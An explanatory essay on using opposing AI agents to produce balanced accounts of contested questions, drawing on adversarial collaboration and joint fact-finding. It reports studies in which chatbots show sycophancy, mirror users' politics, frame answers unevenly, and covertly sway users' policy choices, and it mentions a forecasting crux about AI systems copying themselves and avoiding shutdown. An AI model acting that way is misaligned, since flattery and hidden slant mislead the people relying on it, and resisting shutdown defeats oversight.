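# Can Structured Disagreement Between AI Agents Produce Trustworthy Accounts of Contested Questions?

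## What makes an account of a contested question trustworthy?

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because of evidence, values, definitions or a mixture of these. In structured disagreement, several AI agents take opposing positions on such a question, argue over one or more rounds, and produce a single written account that draws the evidence and the positions together. The method borrows from adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with rival views jointly design and report a study, and from joint fact-finding, in which the parties to a policy dispute together choose the questions, experts and methods of an inquiry.

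A growing but still small share of people take disputed questions to AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that a third of those users ask a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports from a Pew Research Center survey that about half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about that year's elections. Neither the 10% nor the 8% covers disputes outside the news, such as disputes over diet or schooling. A chatbot usually gives a single answer, and if that answer favors one side, the reader has little to compare it with.

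### One model, one voice

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that learns from text and answers written instructions (prompts) with text. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes three stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in very large collections of writing. At that point, it may well respond to the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with another question, about the capital of Germany. Developers then train the model on prompts paired with good responses, and it begins to answer questions. Finally, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models pick up sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others without good reason. Developers also write rules for political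 topics and add further instructions and filters to the finished model, only some of which they publish.

The results differ by company in ways that no single user could notice. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who were identical except for the political identity they revealed. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position that mirrored each user's politics, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user. So on the questions where people disagree most, two people can ask the same product the same question and get different treatment.

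The wording of an answer can also be slanted even when the answer takes no side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. It found that models attached caveats to only one side and required more proof for one side than for the other. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the pattern appeared only across many answers. The best of seven leading models scored 47% on the paper's measure of even framing, where 100% would mean no detectable difference between the paired answers.

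Readers may not notice when an account is slanted. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies and a city budget with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM). A short text added before each message made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants mostly moved toward the chatbot's slant, even when it ran against their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education spending by 5.7% on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5%. Only about 54% of the people given a slanted chatbot recognized the slant, and those who did showed no significant resistance to it, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the size of the shifts may not carry over to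 current systems.

The text that Fisher and colleagues added is a persona prompt, an instruction that gives a model a viewpoint, role or identity. In their experiment the resulting slant was hidden from the reader, but persona prompts can also be used with the slant disclosed. An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions, and sometimes its own tools and memory. A single model can run as many agents at once.

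In a three-agent panel on rent control, for example, persona prompts assign one agent to argue for the policy and another to argue against it. Each advocate gathers evidence, writes a case, reads the opposing case and replies. A third agent, the synthesizer, argues for neither side and turns the exchange into one account, the synthesis. Procedures differ in what each agent sees and how many rounds the agents get. The hope is that each advocate will supply facts that the other leaves out, and will object to loaded wording before it reaches the reader.

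That hope has a weak point, since the synthesizer is again a single model, which can produce a slanted text from balanced material. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes a test in which models summarized equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. An even-handed model would have produced about a third of each kind of summary, but with Llama 3 models, between 50% and 56% of the summaries leaned right.

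### Facts, values and definitions

People may disagree about whether rent control works in at least three ways. They may disagree about facts, such as whether controls lead landlords to offer fewer apartments. They may disagree about values, such as whether security for present tenants matters more than cheaper housing for people who have yet to move in. They may also mean different things by "work". A good account can treat each kind of disagreement differently.

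Evidence can, at least in principle, settle a dispute over facts. A good account of such a dispute tells the reader which answer the evidence favors, how strongly, and what further finding would change that assessment. It should be able to change a reader's mind. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) rejects the proposal that a neutral AI system should persuade nobody of anything, because a system trained to leave opinions unchanged would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts supported one side.

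Evidence cannot always settle disputes over values. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson separated disagreement in belief, about what is the case, from disagreement in attitude, about what to favor. As Oxford University Press summarizes his argument, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, which may soften disagreements in attitude, but two people can agree on every fact and still want opposite things. An account that declares a winner at that point goes beyond its evidence. It can instead name the value behind each position and explain what the people disadvantaged by each policy would lose. This also helps undecided readers, who face the same conflict within themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson treated moral problems as personal as well as interpersonal.

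*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) describes a practical test for disputes over definitions, which is to ban the contested term and see whether the parties still disagree. Suppose two sides disagree about whether rent control works. If, without using the word "work", they agree that rent control holds down rents in the apartments it covers and shrinks the supply of others, they had no factual dispute, and the account should give an answer under each meaning of the word. If they still disagree about supply, they have a factual dispute that was hidden by their use of the word.

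Word choice matters even when nobody disputes it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports tests that changed the contested terms in a political question but kept its substance the same. The models' stance shifted with the terms, and in some models it reversed. Political assumptions built into the question had a larger effect on average. An account written in one side's vocabulary may therefore favor that side before it presents any evidence.

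Most real disputes mix the three. Stevenson observed that attitudes determine which beliefs count as relevant. This explains how a tenants' group and a builders' association can both cite accurate figures and never address each other's arguments. An account has to separate the three before anyone can judge whether it has treated them well.

### Five tests

An account must first be accurate, meaning that its factual statements are true. Accuracy is not enough, because, as Stray points out, a writer can deceive with true facts alone. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) lists four ways an answer can favor a side: treating one position as the only defensible one, loading the wording or hedging unevenly, leaving out one side's facts, and passing moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. An answer can hedge unevenly or leave out facts without stating anything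 false.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If a well-calibrated writer attaches 80% confidence to each of fifty claims, about forty should be true. Language models are known to be weak at this, and Timoneda cites research that traces the problem to the tests developers use, which reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. But good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a writer can achieve it just by being cautious. Someone who answers "50%" to a long run of yes-or-no questions will be perfectly calibrated if half of the answers are yes, but those answers won't help the reader tell which ones are.

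An account should also cover the serious positions, in a form that the people who hold them would recognize. A workable test is to count a position as serious if informed people hold it and can support it with evidence or a stated value, rather than merely assert it. When people dispute whether a position passes this test, the account should give the reason for including or excluding it.

A trustworthy account must also give appropriate weight to each position it covers. On factual matters, the weight should be in proportion to the evidence. This idea comes from science journalism. Grimes (2019), in *A dangerous balancing act*, quotes Boyce Rensberger's definition of balanced coverage as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020) adds that such reporting must not hide the existence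 of contrary positions. The rule doesn't apply to pure value disputes, such as whether to favor tenants or newcomers, because evidence can't settle them. Those disputes need a different standard, such as Stray's proposal to look for the answer that the largest equal share of each side would call fair to its view.

The last test is traceability. A reader should be able to follow each important claim to its source and see whether the source supports it. Few readers will do this. In 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Traceability still matters because it lets an editor, an opponent or another agent check the claims on readers' behalf.

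### False balance and false compromise

Procedures built on opposing sides invite two failures, false balance and false compromise. False balance means giving positions equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal. It usually begins as an effort to be fair. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes the mistake to applying the rule that both sides should be heard, which suits opinions, to facts that anyone can verify. In a false compromise, the parties agree on a position that the evidence does not support, by yielding, averaging or using vague wording. False balance can occur without any such agreement.

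An invented example shows how large the error can be. Let A be the claim that a reading program raises pupils' test scores and B the claim that it has no effect, and assume one of them is true. Before seeing any research, a reader considers them equally probable, so the odds are 1 to 1. Of five studies, four favor A and one favors B.

How far a study should move the reader depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of getting the study's result if one claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the other is true. A ratio of 3 in favor of A means that the result would turn up three times as often if the program works as it would if the program does nothing. Suppose that each of the five studies has a ratio of 3 in favor of the side it supports. Provided that the studies are independent, the reader multiplies the starting odds by 3 for every study that favors A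 and divides by 3 for the one that favors B:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 27

The odds are now 27 to 1 for A, which is a probability of 27/28, or about 96%.

Next, suppose that the advocate for B looks up the four favorable studies and finds that two of them analyzed the same data. The second analysis adds no new information, so the pair counts as one study:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%. The correction is real, and it depends on traceability. Nobody could have found the overlap if the account had mentioned "four studies" without naming them.

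If one advocate is certain of A and another is certain of B, a synthesizer that averages their views arrives at 50%, which is where the reader started before reading any studies. If the advocates agree on that figure, or on a sentence such as "the evidence is mixed", they have produced a false compromise. An account that gives each side two paragraphs and does not mention the four-to-one split would be false balance, and it would also leave most readers near 50%.

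Real evidence is less tidy because likelihood ratios are matters of judgment, and studies that share only part of their data would put the odds between 9 to 1 and 27 to 1. The strength of each study also matters, not just the number of studies. If the one study for B were large and careful enough to earn a ratio of 27, four independent studies for A would leave the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. Sometimes the middle position is right. With two equally strong studies on each side, the correct answer would be 50%, and in a dispute over values a compromise may be fair. In the example as it stands, the shared data give the advocate for A a good reason to lower the estimate from 96% to 90%. Lowering it further would require another study or a flaw in one of the remaining ones.

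## What happens when rival scientists run a study together?

Scientists who disagree usually argue in print, through a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who received the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, calls this "angry science" in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. He complains that critics tend to caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides instead run a study together and commit in advance to publishing it jointly.

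The earliest known example in psychology concerned goals at work. Miriam Erez believed that people commit more to a goal and perform better if they have helped to set it, while Gary Latham believed that taking part made no substantial difference. Both had experiments to support them. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how the two reviewed each other's studies and then, with Edwin Locke as mediator, listed differences in procedure that might explain the conflict.

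Latham's and Erez's experimenters presented goals differently, which was hard to see from the published papers. Latham's experimenters thanked the participants, explained who had commissioned the work and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenters stated the score to reach and the time allowed. Four jointly designed experiments showed that this difference was the main reason for the conflicting results. When experimenters assigned a goal and explained it, the goal worked as well as one that participants had helped to set. Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) had not settled everything, so they ended their paper with three separate commentaries.

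Kahneman later coined the name "adversarial collaboration" without knowing of their study. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented the method as new. Locke told the three researchers that it was not, and four months later the journal printed their apology in an *Erratum* (2001).

### From rival claims to a joint paper

The eight-point protocol in the 2001 article still describes the basic procedure. The opponents begin by trying to state their claims narrowly enough that they really conflict, and some claims turn out not to. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) points out that a debate can stall because researchers use one word for different things and never clarify what they disagree about. Chalmers's test of banning the contested word would expose such a case.

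Each side then records what it predicts, which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret an unexpected result. Kahneman learned why this matters from experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible way to fit it to her theory. He did the same when a test she had designed went against his view.

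He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the result is in, theorists reason forward from the theory and rarely see the small amendment that would accommodate an awkward outcome. Once they know the outcome, they can easily find the amendment by working backward. Writing down a prediction beforehand doesn't stop them from amending the theory, but it lets everyone else see that they did.

If the opponents disagree deeply, they choose a colleague they both trust as arbiter. The arbiter keeps the record of predictions, rules on disagreements about the design and controls the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone and report what happened. Many later projects also preregister the study by depositing the design, predictions and planned analyses in an archive before analyzing the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper.

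Under the protocol, both sides accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose one more experiment, since people who dislike a result tend to come up with new ideas about what the experiment should have been.

At the end, everyone signs one article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that both sides accept. Where the two sides still disagree, they write separate discussions of a length fixed in advance. This removes much of the pressure toward false compromise, because they don't have to agree on how to describe the disputed point.

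### The Linda problem

The dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig concerned a well-known puzzle. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. In the original studies, by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B:

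P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call the error a conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

The error shrinks or disappears when the question asks for numbers ("Of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?") and the same person judges both descriptions. Kahneman and Tversky showed that it comes back, even with numbers, when one group estimates the number of bank tellers and a different group estimates the number of feminist bank tellers.

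Hertwig suspected that some participants read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either group, the way we read "We invited friends and colleagues". If so, their higher estimates for that description than for "bank tellers" would not be errors. In a study in Munich, Hertwig asked participants how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted each description. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but it fell to 125 when Hertwig removed the ambiguity by replacing "and" with "who are".

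Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that participants had misread it. He also thought "who are" was such a strong hint that it would prevent the error however they read "and". So he and Hertwig needed a phrase for which they predicted different results. Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but hard to misread. He expected this wording to eliminate the conjunction effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

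Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. In the first experiment, each participant made one estimate about bank tellers, feminists or a combination of the two, and one about a filler category, high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed a second experiment without the filler. Kahneman proposed a third, in which participants ranked and estimated five filler categories as well. The table gives the average estimates, out of 100 people like Linda.

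| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

A conjunction effect occurs when the estimate for a combined description is significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers. In the first experiment, all three phrases ("and", "and are" and "who are") produced the effect. Kahneman had predicted this for "and are", but neither he nor Hertwig had expected it for "who are". Without the filler, only "and" produced the effect, as Hertwig's theory implied. With five fillers, "and are" produced it again.

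Neither man gave up his theory. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out the ambiguity of "and" as the explanation, and that the second had come as a complete surprise. He suggested that people read a phrase more analytically when they judge it in isolation, and proposed testing this by giving participants a mildly distracting task at the same time, which should make the effect return. Hertwig replied that ambiguity explained the second experiment well. He also noticed that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "and are", so a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. Both agreed that fillers matter because they invite comparison, a factor absent from the original dispute.

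The authors report in the article that they disagreed at the start and still disagreed at the end. Kahneman remembers the work as slow and sometimes unpleasant, because he and Hertwig both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. Later evidence on the original question favors Kahneman. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study two decades later in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect appeared with Linda, and ambiguity did not explain it, but the effect did not appear with a second character, James.

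### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate project applied the method to a much larger dispute. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its proponents place the relevant network mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information widely. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important to the process.

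Leading theorists from both camps helped write the plan. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published it before the final results, as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) then reported the tests in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who had epilepsy.

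Neutral teams were to collect and analyze the data without the theorists, but the separation was not quite complete. Melanie Boly appears both as a proponent of IIT and as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients in the list of contributions on the project's website, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

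The first prediction was about where the brain holds information about what a person sees. Software could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using those in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50%, so both theories passed that part. Participants also plainly saw which way a face was turned, but the software could barely detect this from the prefrontal electrodes, though it could from those at the back. This is a problem for GNWT if the workspace is supposed to broadcast everything a person is conscious of.

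The theories also differed on timing. IIT predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image stayed on the screen. The researchers found it, though at only 25 of 657 electrodes. GNWT predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern in the planned analysis. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain this, because the prefrontal electrodes registered the first burst clearly, and electrodes elsewhere registered both.

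IIT did worse on the third prediction, about connections between regions. IIT predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the brain, but the researchers found only brief synchronization. The planned measure did not support GNWT either, although an exploratory one did. Few electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for IIT, so IIT's failure here is less certain than the absence of the second burst.

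The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. IIT's proponents concluded that the results supported their first two predictions and accepted that the third had failed. On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* argues that several analyses validate key GNWT predictions, including a burst between 200 and 800 milliseconds after the image appears, though the *Nature* paper gives the predicted window as 300 to 500 milliseconds. Kahneman, an adviser to the project, had expected the theorists to go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, but IIT's proponents did acknowledge one.

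A harsher dispute began outside the collaboration. After the first results became public in June 2023, news coverage presented IIT as a leading theory. According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, the coverage prompted Hakwan Lau and others to write an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The New York Times (2025) reports that they argued the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims.

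The consortium largely conceded the factual point. Ferrante and colleagues write that the mathematical core of each theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested what its proponents say about the brain. A theorist can therefore revise the brain claims and keep the core. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) calls this a pity, but necessary for comparing the theories at all. The letter's objection limits what the results can show about IIT's core, but the prediction about synchronization, which IIT's proponents had approved, still failed.

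The project also lacked a rule for combining its results, so it was unclear how much one failed prediction should count against two that succeeded. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal method, and a later collaboration on consciousness plans to use one. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a Bayesian scheme that will compare the theories on the predictions each side registered. Like the odds calculation for the reading program, such a scheme requires each side to commit to how probable a result would be if its theory were true.

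Time is another limit. Cogitate took seven years from its first meeting to publication, and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* counts more than two dozen theories of consciousness. Testing them a few at a time at that pace is impractical.

### Agreement on the numbers

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, some say both sides are equally rigid, and others say people at the political extremes are more rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought the three camps together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*.

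The hardest part was agreeing on what to measure. The team listed 44 ways in which earlier studies had measured rigidity and removed any that at least one adversary considered flawed, biased or irrelevant. The only one left was how far people change a belief in response to evidence. Participants rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read about research supporting it, and rated it again. A smaller shift toward the evidence counted as greater rigidity.

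The statements came in matched pairs. Some participants read that the American economy performs better under Democratic presidents, and others read that state economies perform better under Republican governors. The team had tested 26 such pairs on about 2,000 people and kept those that favored neither side.

The two main studies had 6,181 participants in total, and the differences across the political spectrum were tiny. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. In the combined data, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative moved, on average, at most about one point less on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who were one standard deviation more extreme in either direction moved 1 to 1.5 points less.

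All the adversaries accepted these numbers and agreed that the results did not justify broad claims about ideology and rigidity, but they interpreted them differently. Those who believed the right is more rigid could point to a small difference in the same direction in both studies, while those who believed the left and right are equally rigid could point out that the difference was close to zero and disappeared on some measures of ideology. The team had deliberately not agreed in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, which left room for both interpretations.

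Agreeing on a threshold might have left less room for disagreement, but Cogitate's example suggests that some would have remained. Cogitate had criteria for passing and failing, and its theorists still disagreed about what the failures meant. The narrow measure also limits the finding to Americans updating political beliefs in 2022, and one of the 43 rejected measures might have produced a different result.

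### Forecasts about AI risk

Some disputes are about future events that no experiment can make happen sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried an adversarial collaboration on one such dispute, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned participants were AI experts, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

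At the start, the median forecast was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the skeptics. After weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group lowering its forecast. Many participants did not credit the arguments for their changes.

The groups also looked for cruxes, disputed points that would change a party's conclusion if settled. They wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

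The discussion did show that the groups disagreed less about AI in general than the headline figures suggest. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was about how soon and how completely things might go wrong. This helps readers see what the two sides disagree about, and learning it didn't require either side to change its view.

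### Do the adversaries change their minds?

Kahneman argues that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters. He cites experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross, in which people guessed which suicide notes were genuine. The experimenters told them how well they had done, but later said that the feedback had been a mix-up. People who had been told they had done well still thought themselves more empathetic than those who had been told they had done badly.

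Kahneman offers himself as another example. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of behavioral priming, such as one in which people walked more slowly after being made to think of old age. When other researchers could not repeat many of these findings, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not name any important opinion he had changed as a result.

Isch and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on what happens in adversarial collaborations. They heard from 29 scholars in 13 projects, 24 by survey and five by interview. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One such answer was that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. Most respondents described little or no personal conflict, and 27 of the 29 said they would take part in such a project again,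 nine of them with reservations.

No survey respondent said that the results favored their opponent. Several said the results favored their own side, and five complained that their adversary had not changed position enough. Either the projects rarely produced clear winners, or the losers did not recognize that they had lost, or they did not answer the survey.

The survey cannot separate these explanations. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, and two-thirds did not take part. None of the respondents had abandoned an adversarial collaboration. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how often such projects collapse, and it probably makes them look more harmonious than they are.

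The quality ratings call for the same caution. Most respondents rated their joint paper above their other work, and none rated it below, but they were judging their own papers after putting in unusual effort. Nobody measured quality independently or recorded participants' beliefs before and after the collaborations. Clark and Tetlock, who also worked on the rigidity study, are prominent advocates of the method. They and Isch acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend measuring both quality and belief change directly.

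Kahneman still thinks the method is worthwhile, because researchers choose experiments they expect to support their views, often without realizing it. An opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to contradict those views. In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. Onlookers can learn from those failures even if the theorists explain them away.

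### Which features do the work?

None of these projects had a comparison group in which similar rivals worked separately, so nobody can say how much any one feature contributed. The case is strongest for having rivals agree on the tests. Latham and Erez found the cause of their conflict by examining each other's procedures, and the rigidity team discarded 43 measures that at least one member objected to. Both teams changed their work in response to objections before they had results to defend.

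New data also seem to matter. Hertwig and Kahneman each qualified his claims after experiments that surprised them, while the forecasters, who could only exchange arguments and existing evidence, barely changed their minds. But this comparison is weak because the questions differed so much, and rivals can sometimes agree without a joint experiment. Kahneman spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition as much as Kahneman distrusted it, and they agreed on three conditions for trusting it without running one. Both already accepted that intuition sometimes works and sometimes fails, so their question was when it works, which existing research could help to answer.

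An arbiter appears to matter most where trust is low. Kahneman needed one when he worked with Hertwig. The three arbiters in the survey described pausing heated meetings and moving the two sides into separate email threads. One analyzed the data without knowing which condition was which. Their accounts are plausible, but the arbiters were describing the value of their own work.

The scientists' real commitment to their positions is the hardest feature to assess, because all of these projects had it. It made the work slower and less pleasant, and it probably contributed to how stubbornly they interpreted the results at the end. It also gave Hertwig a reason to look for the one experiment whose result Kahneman's theory had not predicted. These cases cannot show whether someone assigned to defend Hertwig's position would have searched as hard.

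## How do opponents in a policy dispute establish shared facts?

In joint fact-finding, the opponents in a policy dispute commission a single inquiry together. Otherwise, each side tends to hire its own experts and dismiss the other side's. Unlike adversarial collaborators, who are researchers and can usually wait for an answer, the opponents in a dispute over a mine or a power plant are companies, residents and public agencies, and someone has to make a decision.

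Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007), in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, trace the habit of hiring rival experts to Philadelphia in 1739, when residents petitioned against the tanneries that were dumping waste into Dock Creek. Benjamin Franklin wrote about the health risks and wanted the tanneries to move. The industry's experts replied that moving would disrupt trade and that more scientific self-regulation would solve the problem.

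Modern disputes follow the same pattern but produce longer records. *Recasting Science* (Ozawa, 1991) describes the dispute that followed the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1972 proposal to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Ethyl Corporation contested each of the agency's scientific claims, and the record of the resulting lawsuit ran to more than 10,000 pages. The court remarked that it contained evidence for "virtually any inference one might care to draw".

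More data may not help if one side owns the data. The CAO, the ombudsman for the World Bank Group's private-sector lenders, handles complaints from people who live near projects those lenders finance. Its *Joint Fact-Finding* describes typical exchanges, such as a community complaining that a mine has polluted the river and the company pointing to clean laboratory results on its website. Another company had long wanted to investigate a complaint about farm chemicals but expected nobody to believe its study.

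### From the first meeting to the findings

A government agency usually convenes the parties and keeps its legal power to make the final decision. It brings in a neutral facilitator, who finds out which groups have a stake and what each wants. The groups choose their own representatives and agree on ground rules, including what will count as consensus. Karl and colleagues define consensus as the support of an overwhelming majority, once everyone has had a chance to object.

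A dispute over the Guadalupe River in San Jose, California, shows how opponents can establish shared facts. In 1996, a local conservation agency threatened to sue over a flood-control project, alleging that the measures to offset its environmental damage did not meet regulators' requirements. Two fishing organizations joined the agency. The following year, all three began negotiating with the project's four sponsors, which included the city and the US Army Corps of Engineers.

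The parties first turn general worries into researchable questions. They can't answer "Is the river safe?" until they specify which substances to measure, where, in which season and against what standard. In San Jose, the parties also agreed at the outset that an acceptable plan had to give at least as much flood protection as the existing one, limit harm to habitat, and be affordable and legal.

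Next the parties choose experts and methods. Some of the San Jose representatives were engineers and others knew policy, so the group set up a technical subcommittee and nominated its members together. The CAO describes a noise dispute in which the parties let one side pick the expert as a shortcut. Neither side was satisfied with the expert's work or objectivity, and they had to start again with a team they chose jointly. Sometimes there are few suitable experts. In an interview for RESOLVE's *Joint Fact Finding Builds Consensus, Makes Partners Out of Adversaries*, Matsuura, a Japanese researcher, said the Fukushima nuclear disaster had damaged trust in Japanese institutions so badly that it would be hard to find experts whom all sides believed.

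Before the study begins, the parties decide how they will use its results, including whether the findings will bind them and whether anyone can appeal. Karl and colleagues also want the agency to promise in writing that it will take responsibility if it departs from the group's recommendations. This serves the same purpose as the recorded predictions in an adversarial collaboration.

The experts then do the research. As they work, they share data with the parties, test how much their results depend on their assumptions, and revise drafts after hearing from the parties. They also list what remains uncertain. The San Jose subcommittee took seven months to report where experts agreed and disagreed about each option's effects on water temperature and on how much water the channel could carry. The full group then applied its criteria and agreed on a plan, which the sponsors, regulators and environmental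 groups ratified in July 1998. Because some uncertainty remained, they also created a team to monitor the river and adjust the plan.

### One document for everyone to criticize

The San Jose group wrote its agreement by the single-text method, in which a neutral drafter writes one document and shows it to every side. The parties criticize it instead of writing rival versions, and the drafter revises it and shows it to them again.

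For example, suppose the first draft of a report says, "The mine has not polluted the river." Residents object that the company took samples only in the rainy season, when high water dilutes any waste. The company objects to any suggestion that it hid something. The drafter changes the sentence to "Samples from three places met the national standard in the rainy season, and nobody has taken samples in the dry season." Both sides can accept this version, which is more accurate than the first and shows what to measure next.

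The drafter might also have satisfied both sides by writing "Concerns about water quality remain." The single-text method doesn't rule out this kind of vague, false compromise, even though it leaves out the only measurements anyone has. A drafter who can't find precise wording that everyone accepts needs permission to print the competing interpretations side by side.

### "Cancer Valley"

In the early 1990s, people in four towns on the Androscoggin River in Maine suspected that a paper mill was causing cancer. The towns had about 15,000 residents, and the mill employed roughly 35% of the area's workforce. A Boston television program called the area "Cancer Valley". Some residents blamed the mill for the deaths of relatives and others feared that the accusation would ruin the local economy, but neither side had scientific evidence.

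State and federal environmental agencies and local residents formed the Northern Oxford County Coalition in 1994. The EPA paid for it because the other participants would not have seen the mill's money as neutral. The first meetings were hostile and unproductive, so the EPA brought in facilitators from the Consensus Building Institute, a nonprofit. The facilitators identified eight groups that needed to be represented, including organized labor, health care providers, businesses and environmental advocates. The members signed the ground rules with little discussion but rewrote them a year later, adding time-outs for domineering speakers and a list where members could record a disagreement and move on.

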